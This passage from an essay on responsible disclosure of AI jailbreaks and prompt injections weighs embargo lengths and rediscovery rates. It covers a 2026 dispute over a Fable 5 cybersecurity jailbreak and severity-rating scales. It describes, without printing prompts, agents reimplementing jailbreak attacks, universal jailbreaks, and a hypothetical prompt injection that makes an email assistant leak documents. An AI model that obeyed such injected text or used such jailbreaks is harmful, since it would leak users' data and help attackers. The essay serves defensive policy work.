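Other researchers restrict some of their material in ways that are harder to defend. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) withholds its database of successful prompts because criminals could use them, yet releases the complete program that searches for such prompts. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with reusable prompt templates and an encrypted archive of test results, but the password is in the paper's appendix, so anyone who reads the paper can open the archive.

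The main reason not to publish an attack tool is that it helps people who couldn't have built one. *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, by the security firm Securosis, defends full disclosure but concedes this point. The firm writes that Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack software, had greatly reduced the skill needed to turn a published flaw into an attack, and it tells other supporters of full disclosure to admit that the practice "helps the bad guys". Marcus Ranum, a critic of disclosure, went further. In an essay summarised in smcalearney's *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007), he thought disclosure had never really been meant to improve security and had only fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits".

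Withholding the tool may now delay misuse much less than it once did. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 papers about jailbreaks and had them write working code for each attack, which took 28 minutes on average. For 8 of the papers, the agents had no official code to consult. Only 2 of the 30 versions fell more than 10 percentage points short of the original paper's success rate, so at least 6 of the 8 written without official code came within 10 points of it or beat it. The agents copied prompt templates word for word from the papers, so a paper without them would probably have been harder to convert. The experiment doesn't show that the attacks would work on current models, because it matched each paper's original tests, which often used older models.

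For many jailbreaks, the demonstration is already a working tool. Anyone can paste a universal jailbreak from a paper into a chatbot, so a researcher who publishes one in full gives unskilled readers everything they need. The hidden sentences are nearly as easy to reuse.

The last objection is that publication can't be undone. Chao and colleagues argued in 2024 that most of the information their prompts could extract was already available through search engines. That was a reasonable defence of publishing prompts for 100 requests to the models of the time, but the prompts will still be public if they work on a later model that can provide more information. The argument also doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the harm comes from the assistant's actions rather than the information it provides. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a warning is no use to a user whose documents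 have already leaked. A researcher has the most reason to wait when the vendor is close to a fix and there is no sign of an attack, and the least when the method is already circulating.

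## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

A published attack nearly always helps someone on each side, so the overall effect depends on how much each side gains beyond what it would have learned or done anyway. If the researcher publishes the hidden sentences that fool the e-mail assistant on day 30, before the vendor has a fix, she gives attackers little when criminals already use similar sentences. Otherwise, many people could be trying hers within days. Customer complaints might lead the vendor to finish its fix on day 40 instead of day 90, but they won't speed up the fix if the vendor has no idea how to solve the problem. Publication makes users safer overall only if the faster fix and any precautions users take prevent more harm than the new attackers cause.

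Economists and security researchers have partly measured how much publishing vulnerabilities in ordinary software helps attackers and defenders. Similar data on jailbreaks and prompt injections are scarce, so the software results are the best starting point, but some don't apply to AI.

### What each side learns

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, wrote about AI research that criminals could misuse, such as programs that generate fake news. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students then published their own version to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both OpenAI and the students borrowed too freely from computer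 security. Their way of weighing a publication also works for reports of jailbreaks, which they didn't discuss.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers, and then whether they could use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the two call the "Goldilocks zone". What a researcher publishes affects who falls into this range. A new idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while finished code mainly helps people who couldn't have written it. The hidden sentences take almost no skill to use, so they could help nearly anyone with an e-mail account.

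The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. For ordinary software, the answers to these three favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software flaws are also usually easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers have a fair chance of finding them without the publication.

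Publishing a flaw in physical locks tends to help attackers more than defenders, because locks are hard to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, which let one key open every door in a building. He saw no complete remedy short of replacing the systems, which building owners all over the world would have had to do by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such a finding was normal in his field.

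Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem because it exploits people's habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to run on ordinary phone calls, and attackers with access to a detector can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

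Their conclusion fits some AI flaws better than others. The e-mail assistant's weakness is closer to a software bug than to a faked voice, because the vendor can make the assistant ask for approval before sending a document. A jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon is closer to nuclear engineering, another of their examples. If two hostile countries both learn how to enrich uranium, each can attack the other more easily, but the knowledge doesn't help either of them build better bunkers.

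Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories each reason this way, attackers get the method even if all ten would have preferred to keep it secret. Each researcher should therefore choose the rule she would want the whole field to follow. They apply this reasoning even to papers that add little to existing work. That seems too strict when the method is already public, because an agreement among researchers can't make it secret again.

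### How a deadline changes a vendor's choice

Publication can also help defenders by making the vendor work faster. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a choice by two parties. A "social planner", which could be a body like CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. A simplified version of the model has five quantities:

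- *T* is the protected period, the number of days between the report to the vendor and publication.
- *τ* (tau) is the day on which the vendor releases the patch.
- *C(τ)* is what the patch costs the vendor, which falls if the vendor takes longer and doesn't have to pull engineers off other work.
- *L(τ, T)* is what users lose to attacks. It grows with every day the flaw stays open, and grows faster once the details are public.
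- *λ* (lambda) is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for example by losing customers. It is normally well below 1.

The vendor chooses the patch release time *τ* that minimises *C + λL*, its patching cost plus the part of users' losses it takes into account. The planner chooses the disclosure deadline *T* that minimises *C + L*, which includes those losses in full. The vendor therefore tends to release the patch later than would be best for everyone. The planner can correct this by shortening *T*, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

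As an example with invented numbers, suppose the e-mail assistant's vendor can fix the flaw in 30 days for $100,000 or in 90 days for $40,000. Users lose $2,000 a day while the flaw is unfixed but secret, and $20,000 a day while it is unfixed and public. The vendor bears a tenth of their losses.

| | Fixed on day 30 | Fixed on day 90, secret until then | Fixed on day 90, published on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
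| Cost of the fix | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Users' losses | $60,000 | $180,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Cost to the vendor (fix plus a tenth of losses) | $106,000 | $58,000 | $166,000 |
| Total cost (fix plus all losses) | $160,000 | $220,000 | $1,300,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor would wait until day 90 to fix the flaw, because waiting costs it $58,000 and a faster fix costs $106,000. If it knows the researcher will publish on day 30, waiting costs it $166,000, so it fixes the flaw before publication. Everyone together is then $60,000 better off than without the deadline.

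However, if the vendor can't finish before day 90 however much it spends, the same deadline costs users more than a million dollars and brings them no benefit. The case for a short deadline therefore depends on whether the vendor can speed up, which is the main uncertainty with AI.

According to Arora, Telang and Xu, a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch. And if some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can set a shorter period, although users who can't may end up worse off. For example, a company that can turn off its assistant's ability to send messages would gain from an early warning, while a customer with no such setting would only be more exposed.

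*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study combined vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure. A hypothetical vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day has about a 26 per cent chance of releasing one within 30 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, the chance within 30 days rises to about 53 per cent.

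This large effect supports Schneier's claim that vendors respond to publicity. But the result doesn't measure how many extra attacks disclosure caused before the patches arrived, so it doesn't establish whether disclosure helped defenders overall. The records also predate large paid bounties and routine 90-day deadlines, and they concern flaws that programmers could patch. An AI vendor might respond to publicity just as eagerly and still have no effective fix to release.

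*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a different model, in which a hacker can either exploit a flaw the vendor discloses or search for an unknown one. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, which also reveals the flaw to the hacker, and users decide whether the update is worth the effort of installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only when finding a new flaw takes the hacker little effort, because a disclosed flaw helps him less if he could easily have found another himself. If AI tools make searching easier, they strengthen the case for disclosure.

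### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The value of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how often attackers find it on their own. In the invented example, users lost only $2,000 a day while the flaw was secret, but they would lose more if more attackers found it independently. If those losses reached $15,000 a day, publishing on day 30 rather than waiting for a fix on day 90 would add $300,000 to users' losses, compared with $1,080,000 in the original example.

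Two groups published very different estimates of this rate in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days that private holders had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, they put the chance that someone else would find and disclose one of these flaws at 5.7 per cent a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from flaws in widely used software. In the July version of their paper, whose abstract appears in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, they estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. In their October revision, the rate was 12.7 per cent for the whole dataset, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android.

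The samples explain much of the difference. RAND's sample came from what The Intercept (2017) describes as the grey market, where people trade working attacks without telling the vendor. These attacks lasted 6.9 years on average, and about a quarter lasted a decade or more. Herr and colleagues studied more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption software OpenSSL, according to Naked Security's report on the first version of their paper. Many people look for and report flaws in these products, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw.

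The two groups also counted different things. RAND counted a flaw only if the second finder disclosed it, while Herr and colleagues counted independent discoveries that left a record. Both sets of figures therefore leave out anyone, including criminals, who found a flaw and kept quiet. In their joint presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) added that the time interval a researcher chooses can significantly change the rate.

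An annual rate is easier to compare with an embargo after converting it to days. If a flaw is equally likely to be rediscovered on every day of the year, and *r* is the chance over a whole year, the chance within *T* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365).

The term in brackets is the chance that no one else finds the flaw within a year, and the exponent scales it to part of a year. For a 90-day embargo, the formula gives a chance of rediscovery of about 1.4 per cent at RAND's rate and 5.4 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent. At either rate, the researcher would probably be the only finder throughout the embargo.

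The formula fails badly for at least one of the products, however, as the July figures for Android show.

| Time | Formula, 5.7% a year | Formula, 20% a year | Measured for Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.0% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 7.1% | Above 21% |

Android's rediscovery rate over a full year was at most about 23 per cent, which would give 6 per cent within 90 days if rediscoveries were spread evenly. The measured 90-day figure is more than three times as high because most rediscoveries came early. In the revised paper, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries for Android and Chrome came in the first month after the original disclosure. This may have happened because several people started examining the same new code at about the same time. The figures may also overstate how early rediscoveries occur, because people stop reporting a flaw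 once the vendor has fixed it.

This timing affects the choice between a 90-day and a 30-day deadline. By the formula, the shorter deadline cuts the chance of rediscovery during the embargo by about two-thirds. But if more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries happen in the first month, the shorter deadline avoids fewer than 40 per cent of them. A 30-day deadline may still be worthwhile because it makes vendors work faster, but it doesn't reduce the risk during the first month, when rediscovery is most likely.

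A researcher can't easily tell which of her findings others will rediscover. RAND found no characteristic that indicated whether a vulnerability would have a long or short life, according to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017). Severe flaws weren't fixed sooner than minor ones. This supports Project Zero's decision to ignore severity when it sets publication dates.

Even a low rediscovery rate can matter if someone keeps many flaws secret for years, because others may find some of them. Herr and colleagues combined their July rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the US National Security Agency was using. They calculated that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That upper limit depends on a guess about the size of a secret stockpile.

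### Measurements and anecdotes from 2026

The 2017 figures date from when people did most of the searching. AI tools have almost certainly raised the rate since then, but there is little evidence of how much.

The best measurement is Google's count of duplicate reports, which is now 15 times what it was in 2023. The average report is also three times as long, because AI agents write many of them. But Google gave neither the number of duplicates nor the total number of reports. If it received 100 reports with 10 duplicates in 2023 and 1,500 reports with 150 duplicates now, duplicates would have risen fifteenfold without becoming a larger share of reports. Like the Linux reports, the count also omits bugs that criminals find and don't report.

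The most striking examples are individual cases. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three, all from a blog post by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare.

In April, Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. At a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent a year, the formula gives about a 2.5 per cent chance that even one other person would find a flaw in that time. Either the old rates are far too low for flaws like this, or this one was unusually easy to find. Anand presumably chose the case because it was extreme, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

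A staff member who handled the reports told Anand that once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports arrive within days. If this is common, it undermines the formula in another way, because people who put similar questions to the same model tend to get similar answers, so their discoveries are not independent. A criminal using the same model is most likely to find the flaws that honest researchers are finding at the time.

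In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed real attacks within a day.

This is good evidence that a short embargo can fail, but it also shows that publication can help attackers. They were using the flaw within 24 hours of the details coming out, while every user was unprotected. Copy Fail, the other Linux flaw that caused such a scramble, had become public a week earlier and may have shown people where to look for this one. Attackers were using Copy Fail within days too.

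In the last case, Anand used a language model to turn newly released security patches for React, a tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. The Decoder reports that experienced engineers used to need days for this. RAND's study found a median of 22 days from discovering a flaw to developing an attack, but Anand started with patches that showed him where the flaws were. The two times therefore can't be compared to measure progress.

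Project Zero goes further and assumes that attackers need no time after a patch. It calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", as Help Net Security reported. This is a sensible planning assumption for a team that has to choose one rule for every vendor. A single half-hour demonstration by an expert makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it.

The assumption also doesn't hold for hosted AI products. Anand could compare the old source code with the new because the React patches were public. If the e-mail assistant's vendor adds a filter on its own servers, an attacker has nothing to download and can only send messages and see which ones stop working. An embargo that continues after the fix may therefore provide more protection for a hosted assistant than for a browser, particularly if other companies' assistants still have the same flaw.

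### Whether an AI flaw can be fixed, and by whom

Recent evidence suggests that the vendor of a hosted model can respond quickly to a particular attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led to the model's suspension. By the end of the month, after less than three weeks' work, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and in the rest the model may reveal information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

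The figure is Anthropic's own and applies to one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against attackers who know about it and adapt. Such attackers defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A vendor that responded to every report with a classifier like this could end up with a model that programmers don't want to use.

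The same case shows how hard it can be to judge what attackers would gain. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If these results are right, a criminal who learned the technique would have gained almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but comparing a jailbroken model with the alternatives is the right test. Any researcher who wants to publish a jailbreak could run it.

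Only whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can add a classifier to it. Whether this makes publication more dangerous depends on who is running the model.

An attacker who jailbreaks a model is usually running it himself. He can leave out any filter, and with some skill he can retrain the model to stop refusing. A published jailbreak saves him effort but gives him little that he couldn't get another way. The greater danger is that the same wording also works on a hosted model with more dangerous knowledge. A prompt injection targets a model that someone else runs. Publication helps defenders much more in this case, because a warning lets the company running the model add protections around it.

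The companies and their critics disagree about how quickly vendors can fix jailbreaks on hosted models. Google has said that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Both could be right, because they may be talking about different goals. Making a model refuse every harmful request, whatever its wording, is a long-term research problem. Blocking one known family of attacks can take weeks, as Anthropic's classifier suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A report about one of these jailbreaks barely helps a vendor that has to deal with them one at a time, but a good report could help it block dozens if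 a few examples are enough to block a whole class.

This disagreement affects the case for publication. If a vendor can block a class of attacks within weeks, a deadline gives it a reason to do so, and the published details will no longer work for most attackers who read them later. If the vendor can only block the exact wording, attackers will adapt what they read, and users will face more attacks without a lasting fix. The last column of the invented example shows the same harm, but there it ends on day 90. Until there is better evidence, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view seems stronger for narrow, well-described techniques and Google's for jailbreaks in general.

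### Which flaws suit short, long or permanent secrecy

The evidence doesn't support the same embargo length for every flaw. Short embargoes make the most sense when the vendor can fix a flaw quickly and other people are likely to find it. Long ones make sense when a fix is possible but slow and few people have the skill to find the flaw. Permanent secrecy makes sense only for details that stay dangerous whatever the vendor does.

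| Flaw | What the details give attackers | Who can fix it | Suitable secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug that AI tools find easily | Little, since many could find it themselves | The vendor, and then users who install the patch | Short |
| Simple prompt injection in a hosted assistant | A usable attack until the fix, and little afterwards unless it works elsewhere | The vendor, for everyone at once | Short, ending soon after the fix |
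| Attack that took rare skill to find and works on several vendors' models | A method they probably wouldn't have found | Each vendor separately | Long, with an end date |
| Prompt injection in an open-weight model | A usable attack on products that nobody has protected | Each company that runs the model | Short for a general warning, long for the exact wording |
| Universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon | Knowledge that stays dangerous after a fix | The vendor can block the technique, but nobody can make the answers harmless | Permanent for the wording and answers |

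Even a long embargo needs an end date, because without one a vendor that bears only part of its users' losses will tend to take too long to fix the flaw. The date can move if the vendor shows progress.

The easiest argument against permanent secrecy is that attackers are already looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But a group that has to train its members can probably use a working jailbreak without being able to invent one reliably, so publication would help it. Defenders would gain little, since the researcher can send the wording to the affected vendors privately.

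Better data could change several of these judgements. The most important missing figure is how often attackers, rather than researchers, find a flaw during its embargo. Software vendors struggle to measure this because attacks happen on their customers' machines. The vendor of a hosted assistant may be able to do better. If it keeps logs, it can search them after each report for earlier uses of the same attack. A vendor that published the results for a year's reports, without the prompts, would provide the first direct estimate of how much protection its embargoes provide.

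Rediscovery rates for AI flaws are also missing, although some companies must already have some of the data. OpenAI limited its April reward to the first successful tester, so it had to know who came first, and any bounty that pays only for new jailbreaks has to identify duplicates. Google's fifteenfold figure would be far more useful alongside the total number of reports and the number of distinct flaws.

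Few outsiders know how long jailbreak fixes take or how long they last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. It would also need to retest old attacks on new versions, because a vendor could block a technique in ten days and let it return in the next release, leaving users no safer than before despite the quick fix.

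## Who judges severity and releases the details

How long to keep a flaw secret depends partly on how dangerous it is, and the people involved may disagree about that. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for more than two weeks. They had no agreed scale for measuring the danger and no neutral body to consult.

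### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

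Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating one attack. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). It called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

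Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, without explaining the threat. At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

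The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with Anthropic's new classifier.

The order cited national security but gave no details, so the government's reasons are known mainly from what officials said elsewhere. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* repeats a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak.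 If true, that would make the order easier to justify, but Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear what evidence they had.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, though it had a large commercial interest in saying so. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as simple, already known and within reach of other public models. The company argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything new. Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She is a more independent judge than Anthropic, although Anthropic showed her the report.

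Anthropic assessed what the technique had produced in Amazon's tests, while officials may have worried about what it could produce next from such a capable model. Evidence that the test results were harmless doesn't settle whether later results would be. Outsiders can't easily settle this either, because Amazon wouldn't discuss its talks with officials and most of the public technical detail came from Anthropic.

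### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores four things:

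- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. It scores highest if the model's answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert. It scores lower if many answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many different targets or hacking tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
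- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The rater may raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix, or a single very dangerous answer, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

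Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used software Log4j. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe because it would have given the attacker something he couldn't get elsewhere. Jailbreaking a model into finding the same flaw today scores zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

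Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. CVSS rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. The two scores would have differed most just after the flaw became public on 9 December 2021. The security company Check Point saw 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days (ITPro's *Log4Shell*). A jailbroken model that found the flaw on the third day would have added almost nothing, although the flaw was then extremely dangerous. A low CJS score is therefore no reason to delay fixing a vulnerability that the model has found.

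### Who sets the baseline, and whether raters would agree

The capability gain score depends on which models the rater compares with the jailbroken model. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself. A tester can make a weaker model seem more capable by telling it where to look. The ARTEMIS agent, for example, missed some flaws but found them after researchers gave it hints. A fair comparison would give each model the same information and number of attempts, and someone outside the company would repeat it.

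The baseline could also hide a problem that all vendors share. Suppose one jailbreak works on five equally capable models. Each vendor could say that its own model gives attackers nothing new, because attackers could jailbreak one of the other four. Raters could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with what other models do with their safeguards working, but the draft doesn't clearly require that.

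Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, uses a scale that counts affected vendors directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*),

where *V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* is the share of models, *R* is the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80 per cent fidelity scores 6.95. This is useful for deciding how many companies to warn. But the formula has no term for whether the answers were available elsewhere, so it couldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5.

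Two raters could easily disagree on a CJS score. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's technique a capability gain of 0, which makes the other three scores irrelevant. An official who expected the technique to unlock more of the model's abilities could have given it a high score. The draft gives no figures on how often raters agree. The designers of CVSS version 4.0 did more to base their scores on many people's views. They sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups, according to the user guide republished by CISO2CISO (2023). The ordering therefore doesn't come from one company, though two people may still rate the same flaw differently.

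The discoverability score is a particular problem for disclosure because a researcher can raise it by publishing. A jailbreak she keeps secret scores low, which may give the vendor less reason to hurry, but publishing it to speed up the fix makes it more severe. A vendor should therefore also estimate the score as it would be after publication, since the secret may not last.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that raters score four factors, much like Anthropic's, from 0 to 3 and add the scores. With a simple sum, a jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools (1) but is broad, easy to use and public (3 each) would score 10. One that unlocks nearly everything the model can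 do (3) but is narrow, difficult and obscure (1 each) would score only 6, although a skilled attacker would much prefer it. The Forum tries to prevent this by using capability gain to set a minimum and maximum rating. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. It advises against relying on the scale until then.

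Both scales cover only hacking. A jailbreak that reveals how to make one pathogen might score 0 for breadth, even though one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. The scales also don't fit a chatbot that treats one group of people worse than another, because the harm can occur without an attack. They fit prompt injection poorly too, because the sentences that make the e-mail assistant leak a document harm the user without giving the attacker expert hacking advice. The vendor would do better to rate that flaw by what the assistant can reach and how often the attack works.

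### Five possible judges

A better scale would still leave open who should apply it. The table compares the main candidates.

| Judge | Knowledge | Incentive | Reach across vendors | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Knows the attack best, but can't see the vendor's logs | May exaggerate to gain credit or a reward | Can write to anyone, but may get no reply | Others can check her claim if she shares the evidence |
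| Vendor | Knows its product and users, but little about rivals' products | A low rating protects its reputation | Its own products | Customers and regulators, who may never see the report |
| Industry group | Combines the knowledge of several vendors | Members all benefit from mild ratings | Its members | Mainly its members |
| Independent coordinator | Sees reports about many products, but needs outside specialists | Little reason to favour either side, unless vendors fund it | Any vendor willing to cooperate | Can publish its reasons and its record |
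| Government | May have secret intelligence, but less technical detail | Likely to get more blame for an attack than for a needless ban | Any company under its laws | Courts and legislators, if it explains its reasons |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the most direct experience of developers judging severity. They report that developers listen to FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Two developers may rate the same kind of flaw very differently. A developer may be right to dispute a finding, since finders can overestimate their own discoveries, but neither side has anyone to appeal to.

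A finder's incentives can be hard to judge. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, but it also sells cloud services to many customers who would suffer from new cyberattacks. The government wasn't a neutral judge either. Officials had clashed with Anthropic over AI regulation and military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. That history makes a secret explanation for the order harder to accept, though it doesn't show that the order was retaliation.

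An independent coordinator is best placed to rate a flaw that affects several companies, because it can compare their evidence and has the least to gain from a particular answer. It still needs the vendor to share logs and test results. Of the five, only a government can force a company to act, so it needs some emergency powers. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent and fair process. If officials had to state a severity level and their reasons, even with the technique left out, outsiders could at least see what the two sides disagreed about.

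Whoever rates a flaw shouldn't also have an unlimited right to keep it secret. A vendor that can call a jailbreak minor and then enforce a non-disclosure agreement never has to defend its rating. The finder could challenge that rating without publishing the jailbreak's wording, by announcing the rating she proposed, the vendor's rating and the date of the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors publish their rating rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include those decisions.

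### Coordinating bodies that exist now

CERT/CC comes closest to an independent coordinator for AI flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it can review reports, check whether other companies' products have the same weakness, assign CVE numbers, and publish notes that warn vendors, companies that build on their products, and users. CERT/CC can't force a company to fix a flaw, but its long-standing policy of publishing after a set period gives vendors a reason to respond. It has less experience with flaws that are not considered security vulnerabilities.

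FLARE-AI, launched on 1 July 2026, helps researchers report flaws to CERT/CC and other recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher warning a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. FLARE-AI has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and suggests recipients based on the answers. At launch it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so researchers had to contact the others themselves.

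Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts in designing FLARE-AI, including staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But advising on a form doesn't commit a company to act on the reports that arrive through it. Each recipient also judges severity for itself, so companies could rate the same report differently.

In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the largest vendors, formally agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* includes jailbreaks among its examples. The agreement is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes its scope as narrow, limited to risks to national security and public safety. A member could use it to warn other members about a jailbreak that elicits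 dangerous biological information, but probably not about a model that discriminates against job applicants.

The agreement is between companies, so an outside researcher depends on a member to pass on her finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use the channel. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one company is likely to reach the rest.

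### Proposed clearinghouses

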